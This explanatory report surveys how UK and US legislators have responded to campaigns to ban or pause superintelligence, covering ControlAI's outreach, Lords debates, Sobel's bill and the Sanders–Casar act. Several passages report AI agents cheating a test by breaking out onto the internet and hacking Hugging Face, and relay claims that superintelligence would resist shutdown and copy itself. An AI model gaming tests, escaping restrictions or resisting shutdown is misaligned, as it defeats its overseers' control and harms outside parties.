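# How parliaments and governments have responded to calls to ban superintelligence

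## What the ban campaigns ask for and how a legislature can respond

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since late 2024, campaign groups have asked legislators to ban its development, arguing that nobody knows how to control such a system and that losing control could lead to human extinction. More than 125 members of the UK Parliament have endorsed the view that superintelligence is a security threat, and in September 2026 legislators brought forward bills to ban it in the UK and the US. Neither country has enacted one.

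Support for "a ban" is harder to count than those figures suggest, because reporters and campaigners use the word for several different demands. A politician who wants to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and one who wants to jail people for building superintelligence can both be described as supporting a ban.

### Red lines, regulation, moratorium, prohibition

A red line is a specific AI use or behaviour that governments declare unacceptable while other development continues. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. Its examples include a rule against handing nuclear launch decisions to AI systems, a principle that the United States and China already accept. Under such a rule, a company could build as capable a system as it liked, provided nobody let it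 decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That probably helps explain how OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, could sign.

Binding regulation puts legal duties on developers, such as testing a model or obtaining a licence, and allows those that meet the duties to continue their work. According to the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of the 125 British parliamentarians whose names were collected by the London campaign group ControlAI, their coalition supports "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". That wording does not commit signatories to making superintelligence illegal, although ControlAI wants a ban.

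A moratorium is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The American bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, includes a moratorium on advanced AI development until guidelines are in place, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then enforce a separate prohibition on superintelligence. The pause and the prohibition differ in scope, so a legislator could sensibly favour either without the other.

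A prohibition makes developing superintelligence an offence, whatever the developer's purpose or safeguards. The clearest example is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft that Sobel took to the Commons, which would outlaw developing, deploying and operating such systems in the United Kingdom. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill would also curb precursors (capabilities or lines of research that lead towards superintelligence) and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

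Campaigners combine these demands. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls on countries to immediately adopt policies including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. A legislator who agrees to "support the campaign" may mean only the licensing system.

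### Where the demand for a ban came from

Most campaigners start from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. In it, the Center wrote that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no law or other specific remedy. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Campaigners have relied on those names ever since. The signatures are fair evidence that serious people take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the same people want a prohibition.

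ControlAI proposed a three-phase plan in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep geopolitical rivalry or a rogue project from undermining those restrictions. Scientists would build the foundations for transformative AI under human control only after that, including a reliable way to measure intelligence. The 20 years are a target for how long the first phase's measures should hold, and the plan allows for very powerful AI afterwards.

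ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is to write policies aimed at superintelligence and its precursors, then brief every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. The group began with British lawmakers in November 2024. ControlAI reports that in less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians came out in support, over a third of those it had briefed. It has since briefed more than 150, as well as the Prime Minister's office.

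One in three is a striking rate for a small organisation with an alarming message, but it is the group's own figure, and parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction risk are unlikely to be a random sample of Parliament. ControlAI also defined success as recognising the risk and supporting binding regulation, so the pilot gives little indication of how many of those people would have voted for a prohibition.

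The demand reached a mass audience on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published a statement of its own. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They attach two conditions for lifting it, and both must hold:

1. scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and
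2. the public strongly supports going ahead.

The campaigns define superintelligence as systems that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists have reached consensus and how much public support is enough.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside it. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as the institute's site now dates it), reports that 64% thought developers should hold off until scientists agree superintelligence is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. From the second figure, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support this claim, because people who don't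 support the status quo may want light regulation or have no opinion. The 64% is the figure relevant to the request.

The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and its statement page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Some campaigners in 2026 have cited more than 136,000, so it is safest to treat the page's figure as a minimum.

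The statement uses the word "prohibition", but a halt that ends when two conditions hold is a moratorium in the sense used above. Commentators have described it both ways. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* referred to a "Superintelligence Moratorium", while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained that the ban would last until the technology was safe. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A minister could accept Russell's reading without agreeing to create a criminal offence.

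### What a member can do alone

A politician can respond publicly to a campaign in several ways. In rough order of increasing difficulty, these are signing a statement, asking a question, holding a debate, tabling an amendment, introducing a bill, securing government backing, passing a statute and concluding a treaty. Any determined member can attempt the steps up to introducing a bill, but the later ones are much harder because they need the support of a government or a majority.

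Just over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's ban bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), compared with the 125 who back binding regulation. The difference may be partly due to reluctance to support a ban and partly to timing, since the letter is dated three days after Sobel introduced the bill.

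A parliamentary question obliges a minister to answer on the record. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatens national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied two weeks later that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence, that the government had to take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules already covered AI. Her reply appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The questioner got an official acknowledgement but no promise of new powers.

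Members can make the whole case in a debate. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international agreement against it. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake took up the subject in the Commons in the autumn. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, described his plan to ask for binding rules, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a November debate as the chamber's first on that topic.

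In a House of Lords question for short debate, a peer puts a question, others speak and a minister replies. Guidance that the House adopted in 2011 limits the debate to an hour and a half and advises members to keep the subject narrow (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 8th November 2011*, 2011). *Debates in the House of Lords*, which uses the older name "unstarred question", notes that peers do not normally vote at the end. The debate can draw out the government's position and show how many peers care, but it can't change the law, commit the House to a view or oblige a minister to act.

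An amendment comes closer to legislation, because it proposes wording for a bill already before Parliament and needs no separate slot in the timetable. In 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed one that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs support it, according to ControlAI, which advised on the text. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the wording could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. The power would apply only in an emergency, and a company could go on developing superintelligence until a minister used it.

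### How a bill starts, and how one voice stops it

Sobel introduced the ban bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure for backbenchers, who are MPs that are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople. As UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Bills* explains, the MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law, another MP may speak against it, and the House decides whether to allow the bill to be introduced. If it does, the bill has had its first reading.

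The UK Parliament describes such bills as often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed", and few of them become law. The sponsor doesn't need a finished text when introducing the bill. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) explains that the MP names a date for second reading, the first debate on the bill's principles, and joins a queue. If the bill hasn't been printed by that date, it can go no further.

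The main obstacle for a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister, is the queue for debating time. The Commons normally debates these bills only on Fridays, from 9.30am to 2.30pm. A typical session has 13 such Fridays, or 65 hours in total by the Hansard Society's count. On the first seven, MPs who came high in a lottery called the ballot get priority. Debate on each bill has no time limit, so the first bill on the list can take up the whole day.

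At 2.30pm debate ends and the Clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs have not reached. A bill can pass its second reading without debate if nobody objects, but a single MP can stop it by calling out "Object", without giving a reason. The objector is often a government whip. According to the record republished by Westminster Brief, objections halted more than two dozen bills in a row on 11 July 2025, on subjects from fireworks to hospice funding. The sponsor can then name another Friday for the bill, but it may be months away. The Climate and Nature Bill was put off from July 2025 to the end of May 2026.

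Sobel's bill got a second-reading date of Friday 13 November, but a bill in that queue has almost no chance of progressing if the government opposes it.

In the US Congress, a member of either chamber can introduce a bill without permission or a vote. The bill receives a number, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Referral is routine and implies no approval. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, then decides whether to hold a hearing or put the bill to a committee vote. Most bills get neither. A chair can block a bill by doing nothing, which has the same effect as calling out "Object" but leaves no record of opposition. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026, and that Congress ends in early January 2027.

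### What needs a government

In Britain, ministers can save a private member's bill by giving it extra time, though the Hansard Society says they rarely do. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel spoke that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In the United States, a similar bill would need the support of the majority party's leaders in each chamber, and normally of the president, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

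A statute would bind developers within one country. ControlAI has always treated that as an intermediate stage. It wants individual nations to legislate first and then build pressure for a treaty, reasoning that without one, a company or a rival state could build superintelligence elsewhere. Backbenchers can't negotiate treaties, so the British bill would require ministers to seek one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example agreement that governments might sign, under which states would hold off on building superintelligence until it could be developed safely. The drawbacks it lists are that the United States would give up its technological lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. Unlike a backbencher signing a statement,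 a head of government who signed the treaty would have to answer for all of these consequences.

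## Members of the UK Parliament who back a ban

ControlAI's British campaign began with a request that most politicians could easily accept. Its four-sentence *Campaign Statement* first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Signatories then credit specialised AI with helping growth, science and public services, and add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they call on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

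The signatories of the statement ask for regulation rather than a ban. They make a claim about security themselves, but on the risk that AI could wipe people out, they say only that eminent people have warned of it.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models. A Labour MP could therefore sign without rebelling, and a Conservative could sign to point out that ministers had not kept the promise. That probably helps explain why the list includes John McDonnell from the Labour left and Desmond Swayne from the Conservative right, along with Greens, Scottish and Welsh nationalists, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford.

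ControlAI wanted more than the statement from the start. Below the statement, it invites members to introduce a full draft bill, which was written with the help of parliamentary lawyers and has already been presented to No. 10. It describes the bill as a "surgical" one to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models. But in October 2024, before it approached any British lawmakers, the group published its plan to stop anyone building superintelligence. Its aim hardly changed over the next two years, but its supporters in Parliament became more open about asking for the same thing.

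Sobel is the clearest case. In his December 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he complained that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year after the election. He asked for regulation that "redirects AI companies away from developing uncontrollable superintelligence". Although he still called this regulation, its purpose was to stop companies from building such systems at all, which the campaign statement had not included.

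### How the list grew

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that when ControlAI started, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. lgonza, who wrote the article, discloses belonging to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The article's figures come largely from ControlAI.

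lgonza dates the first cold approaches to December 2024, a month later than ControlAI does. Either way the first signatures came that winter, since ControlAI counted more than 20 supporters within three months of starting. The total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported from the group's blog. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told the reporter that most lawmakers still hadn't heard of superintelligence and its dangers, and that more were joining every week.

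By 5 May 2026 the list had 125 names. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The 125 "UK parliamentarians" in the headlines therefore include devolved legislators, though people often take the figure to mean only MPs and peers. The near-equal split suggests about 46 MPs, or roughly 7% of the Commons, which is enough to secure debates and sign a joint letter but far too few to pass anything.

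The campaign's growth has also slowed, from about eight new names a month in its first year to about five a month from then until May. In the summer, Sobel still put the figure at "over 125". The most receptive members may have already signed, or ControlAI's small team may have moved on from collecting names to drafting amendments and bills.

About three ControlAI policy advisers handled the UK briefings, and the signatures came out of more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza, just under half of the politicians who had not backed the cause before a meeting went on to sign. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with between five and ten signatures. Most members on the list seem to have signed because ControlAI persuaded them in a briefing, rather than because their constituents demanded it.

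Some members have stayed close to the original request. Baroness Berger, who is on the list, told Fortune (2026) in July, just after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another company, that she wanted the danger "front and center of all our discourse". She said that global regulation would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal".

### Lord Fairfax asks for a prohibition

On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, became the first peer in 2026 to put the full demand for a ban to ministers. In the record that Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes, he calls superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and asks for a ban both in Britain and by international agreement. The House of Lords Library briefing for the debate quotes a more cautious warning from the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, about "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that may evade human control.

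Fairfax argued that the leading companies are racing to build something they themselves consider dangerous, possibly by 2030, and are also developing machines that can improve themselves. Fairfax said people would be unable to shut down systems more intelligent than themselves, because "they simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". Fairfax thought there might be five years left to act. Baroness Cass agreed with almost all of this argument but thought five years was optimistic.

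Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, asked the government to join those who had called for a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". That condition makes his proposal a moratorium, like the Future of Life Institute's. The best AI systems depend on advanced chips, which manufacturers make with scarce lithography machines and companies install in enormous data centres, some of them in Britain. A government could monitor or intervene at each stage, and Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

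Other members shared the concern but proposed different responses. Baroness Harding pointed to the Warnock inquiry of 1982 to 1984, which decided what scientists should do with human embryos before most of it was possible, and proposed a similar exercise for AI. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister and one of the signatories on ControlAI's list, called for an agreed definition of human-level AI and better-coordinated global standards, but not for a ban. Baroness Kidron, another signatory, was at least as concerned about British dependence on American technology companies as about superintelligence. She thinks AI will escape control because people "have designed systems in which no one is responsible", a problem that a ban on superintelligence would do little to fix.

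The speeches overlapped a good deal, and Baroness Cass skipped some prepared quotations because earlier speakers had used them. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping with the speech, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned the group's briefings. Campaigners properly brief peers on every subject, but several members cited the same open letter and the same remarks by Anthropic executives, so they did not reach their conclusions independently.

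### The moratorium debate

Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". He had already asked an oral question about superintelligence that Monday. In that exchange, republished by Westminster Brief, a minister replied that people still dispute what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it.

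Hunt's speech was milder than the question. He said he was not a Luddite and urged the government to build in safeguards, alongside an international agreement, so that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speech was mostly about whether such an agreement is realistic. He noted that the superpowers signed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and that more than 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also used Harding's example of the 14-day limit on embryo research, which Warnock proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. A limit can therefore be set before the technology to exceed it exists.

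The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "frankly, our only hope", though he said it would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce. He told the House that in a 2022 survey most AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction, and that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. (Other accounts of such surveys give lower typical estimates, but his argument requires only a 1% risk.) The Bishop of Hereford, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that a moratorium is "the only safe way forward" until developers can build those qualities into machines and shut the machines down safely. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, asked ministers to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence internationally.

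Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, made the best case against the government's existing approach, which is to have each sector's regulator oversee how AI is used in that sector. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator," he said. This is a serious objection if superintelligence would be as capable as its developers hope, because rules on use work only if someone can enforce them.

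The same speech shows how easily the various demands are confused. Clement-Jones described the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as including a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, but those conditions come from the Future of Life Institute's separate statement. He also listed ControlAI's proposals, including a ban, directly after noting that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign. They had signed the campaign's statement, which asks only for regulation. He also overstated his main precedent, telling peers that every country signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009.

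### Sympathisers who thought it out of reach

Four peers accepted that the danger was real and still doubted the remedy, for quite different reasons.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would neither regulate AI nor help other countries to do so. In the meantime, she wanted Britain to act alone by requiring researchers to tell the government what they are working on and companies to report and audit how they use AI.

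Lord Tarassenko concluded, after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on regulating general AI. The consultation would consider whether the law should compel companies to open their models for safety testing, which they now do by voluntary agreement. Lord Patel also said that moratoriums "will not work", and suggested cooperating with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia.

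The Conservative Lord Markham opposed "a one-sided moratorium" because he worried about who would keep developing superintelligence if others stopped. North Korea has nuclear weapons, even though they require uranium enrichment and the resources of a state, and other countries can see the work going on. He argued that superintelligence would require far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. Since the first to build it might take everything, he feared North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first more than he feared the West doing so.

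Hunt had asked for an international ban, and Markham's point has more force against a purely British one, which nobody in the room had proposed. Markham's claim about concealment is also hard to reconcile with Goldsmith's account of scarce machines and vast data centres. Al-Qaeda is unlikely to train the most advanced systems if doing so continues to need that much hardware, though Markham may turn out to be right if the requirement falls steeply. Neither debate settled the question, perhaps because speeches were limited to four minutes.

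Of the ten peers who spoke besides the minister, five leaned towards a moratorium or prohibition and four against. The tenth, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, wanted an assurance that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence at all. Four of the five in favour (Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones and the bishop) appear on ControlAI's list, and none of the four doubters does. Signing the mild statement therefore seems to go with sympathy for something stronger, at least among members keen enough to attend, though Camrose and Kidron show that it doesn't always. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, offered no moratorium.

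### A power to switch AI off

Supporters in the Commons first tried a smaller step than a ban. Sobel's shutdown amendment, NC12, dates from 18 March 2026 and would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting networks and essential services. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it, including McDonnell and Swayne.

The power would cover AI systems as well as data centres, but only in an "AI security or operational emergency". As lgonza summarises the text, that means a situation reasonably likely to bring about one of the following:

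- large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious damage to national security
- severe harm to human life on a large scale.

The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The shutdown power would apply in any such emergency, whatever kind of AI caused it. An MP who did not believe superintelligence was possible could therefore have voted for the power as a precaution against other threats, such as a runaway hacking tool.

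Sobel, defending NC12, told *The Telegraph* in remarks reproduced by ControlAI that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". But a shutdown order helps only if the system can't avoid it, and Fairfax had told the Lords in January that a superintelligence would not let anyone switch it off. If that's right, NC12 would work against the AI systems that come before superintelligence but not against superintelligence itself.

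The amendment seems to have made no progress in the Commons. The House had not considered it by early May. Later in the summer Sobel encouraged the Lords to take it forward in the autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not added it to the bill. It isn't clear that either House has voted on it. lgonza describes the tabling as the first time Parliament has "considered" binding powers against catastrophic AI risk. That description is generous, because members can table an amendment without anyone debating it.

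### Sobel's case for a ban

By then Sobel had decided that a kill switch was not enough. He explained why in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which PoliticsHome published shortly before he introduced the ban bill.

Sobel began with the July incident in which OpenAI's systems, looking for ways to cheat in a test, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that a kill switch would be useful against systems like those but is "not without its limits", and that it does not address systems smarter than the engineers and security services in charge of them. He argued that if a company builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, nobody will control it, and it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. In his view, a country could not own it as a weapon, because it would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous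 to the country that built it as to everyone else.

That last step turns an argument for caution into an argument for prohibition. If superintelligence would turn on whoever builds it, no country would gain by winning the race, and even a government that cares only about its own security should want the race stopped. Markham's worry is that Britain's rivals might get it first, which would be a reason for Britain to want it if it were a weapon. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody could control such a system.

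Sobel states that claim as a certainty, but his evidence doesn't establish it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a leading developer failed to contain systems much weaker than superintelligence, which is a good reason to doubt that the company could contain stronger ones. It doesn't rule out a future method that could. Sobel's wording, "anything resembling today's technical methods", allows for that possibility, though the bill's prohibition on development would apply whatever the method.

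He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, who has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. The word "yet" suggests a delay, whereas the first purpose listed in ControlAI's draft bill is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, with no date given.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law, and Sobel conceded that it might not deliver an international agreement by itself. He hoped, more realistically, that it would make the government face the problem, and he wanted AI safety to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

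His motion came before the House on 8 September 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026), and the House allowed him to bring in the bill.

### The letter to the prime minister

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support of a ban. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists McDonnell, Goldsmith, Foster, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among the signatories. Fifteen of the signatories had been government ministers. The group came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP.

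The signatories also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They wanted a "coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat, an argument the campaign had made since 2024. Sobel told *The Guardian* that he wanted "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created".

The letter is the best available measure of how many members support a ban as opposed to regulation. Only MPs and peers signed it, so it should be compared with the 93 people at Westminster who had signed the ControlAI statement by May, not with all 125 signatories. The letter made a much harder request but attracted about three-quarters as many names within days of the bill's introduction. McDonnell, Goldsmith, Foster and Butler signed both. Without a full comparison of the two lists, it is unclear how many of the 93 were asked to sign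 the letter and declined, but the letter suggests that many supporters of regulation would also support a ban.

The letter is limited evidence of support for a ban in Parliament. Its 70 signatories are about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and signing a letter to a prime minister does not commit them to vote for a ban. Peers can sign more freely than MPs because they do not face election. Some signatories may also have cared mainly about the G20 request and seen the bill as a way to draw attention to it.

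### A committee asks for less than its chair

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses. In September, within a week of Sobel introducing his bill, the committee made a more modest demand for a comprehensive AI bill. According to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026), the committee warned that existing legislation could not manage the technology's risks and called for a new system of oversight set out in statute.

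The newspaper presented the report against a background of market panic about extinction, but the committee's main concerns were threats to human rights and gaps in regulation. The committee asked for binding regulation of AI in general, which would cover much more technology than Sobel's bill but be much less drastic for developers. Its request is closer to the last sentence of ControlAI's statement than to a prohibition.

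A chair can consistently hold both positions, because a committee report needs the agreement of members from several parties, while a single MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill. The inquiry backed comprehensive regulation, though the MP who led it wanted superintelligence outlawed. Comprehensive regulation was still more than ministers had been offering. Answering Fairfax's debate in January, Lord Leong had said it would be "very difficult" to cover everything in one AI bill.

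### November

It isn't clear what happened to Sobel's bill on 13 November, the date set for its second reading, but MPs probably did not debate it. Six days later Ben Lake, a ControlAI signatory, was due to lead what Davies called the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. Davies would hardly have called it the first if MPs had already debated a bill to ban superintelligence. With the government opposed, the most likely explanation is that the bill was far down the list and someone objected, or that Sobel postponed it.

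Lake's "first" needs qualifying, because MPs had already discussed AI safety on 10 December 2025, in a debate opened by the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That debate was in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote. Mansfield had also announced a Commons debate led by Lake for the evening of 26 October, which was presumably postponed if the November one was really the first. Either way, it took about two years of campaigning to get the subject a full debate on the floor of the Commons.

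Lake's request was milder than Sobel's. He asked the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence" and to use the G20 presidency to lead international talks. He cited reports of AI systems hacking companies and breaching government systems, and complained that AI was advancing "at a pace that regulation has failed to match". "Restrict" could mean a criminal offence or a licensing requirement. Lake may have chosen the word deliberately, since a backbencher trying to fill a debate has good reason to attract members who would not vote for a ban.

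Supporters have had part of what they wanted on the G20. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI would be at the top of Britain's agenda for the presidency (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He offered four principles for the talks, none of which was a ban on superintelligence: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and AI for good.

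## Legislators elsewhere who back a ban: the United States, Canada and Europe

American legislators began with bills, whereas in Britain ControlAI collected signatures for almost two years before an MP introduced a ban bill. Within twelve months, US senators proposed first to test the most advanced AI, then to stop companies building data centres for it, and finally to outlaw superintelligence. Support narrowed as the proposals became stricter, from a testing bill with sponsors in both parties to a ban proposed by two of the best-known politicians on the American left.

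### From testing to a ban

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and bar developers that didn't comply from deploying their systems across state lines or abroad. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation.

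According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most fields and perhaps modify themselves to get round human control. That is close to what campaigners mean by superintelligence. But a company that complied with the bill could go on building such a system, so the bill is binding regulation rather than a prohibition.

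A second Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. The Senate had sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and by June it had not reached the floor.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, targeted AI data centres instead. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), dates from 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez planned a matching bill in the House.

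The arguments for that bill were mostly about who makes decisions about AI and who is harmed by it. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that a few billionaires were reshaping the economy and democracy while Congress lagged behind. Ocasio-Cortez listed harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. A halt on construction would probably also slow the race to superintelligence, since developers need ever more computing power. But existing data centres would keep running, and companies could build new ones in other countries.

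### The case Sanders and Casar make

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already count as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that equals human reasoning). Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and it became S. 5493 in the Senate.

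Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause, the bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

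The sponsors rely heavily on what AI companies have said about themselves. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office, Sanders argues that the companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology and are losing control of it, so letting them make it more powerful would be irresponsible. The sponsors' main example is the July break-in, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together to get round the company's restrictions.

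Sanders and Casar also quote the companies' promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and present the bill as a way to make them do so.

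This argument is clever because it asks the companies to accept only a rule they have already proposed for themselves. But each company said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, which implies that it would start again once they caught up. Their promises therefore support the bill's pause much better than its permanent ban, which would apply however good the safeguards became.

Casar's comparison with other industries also supports regulation but not a ban. He says that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk. If so, AI companies need inspectors and licences, as food trucks do. The case for a ban depends on the further claim that nobody could build superintelligence safely. The sponsors rely on the same scientists and company leaders as the British campaign to support that claim.

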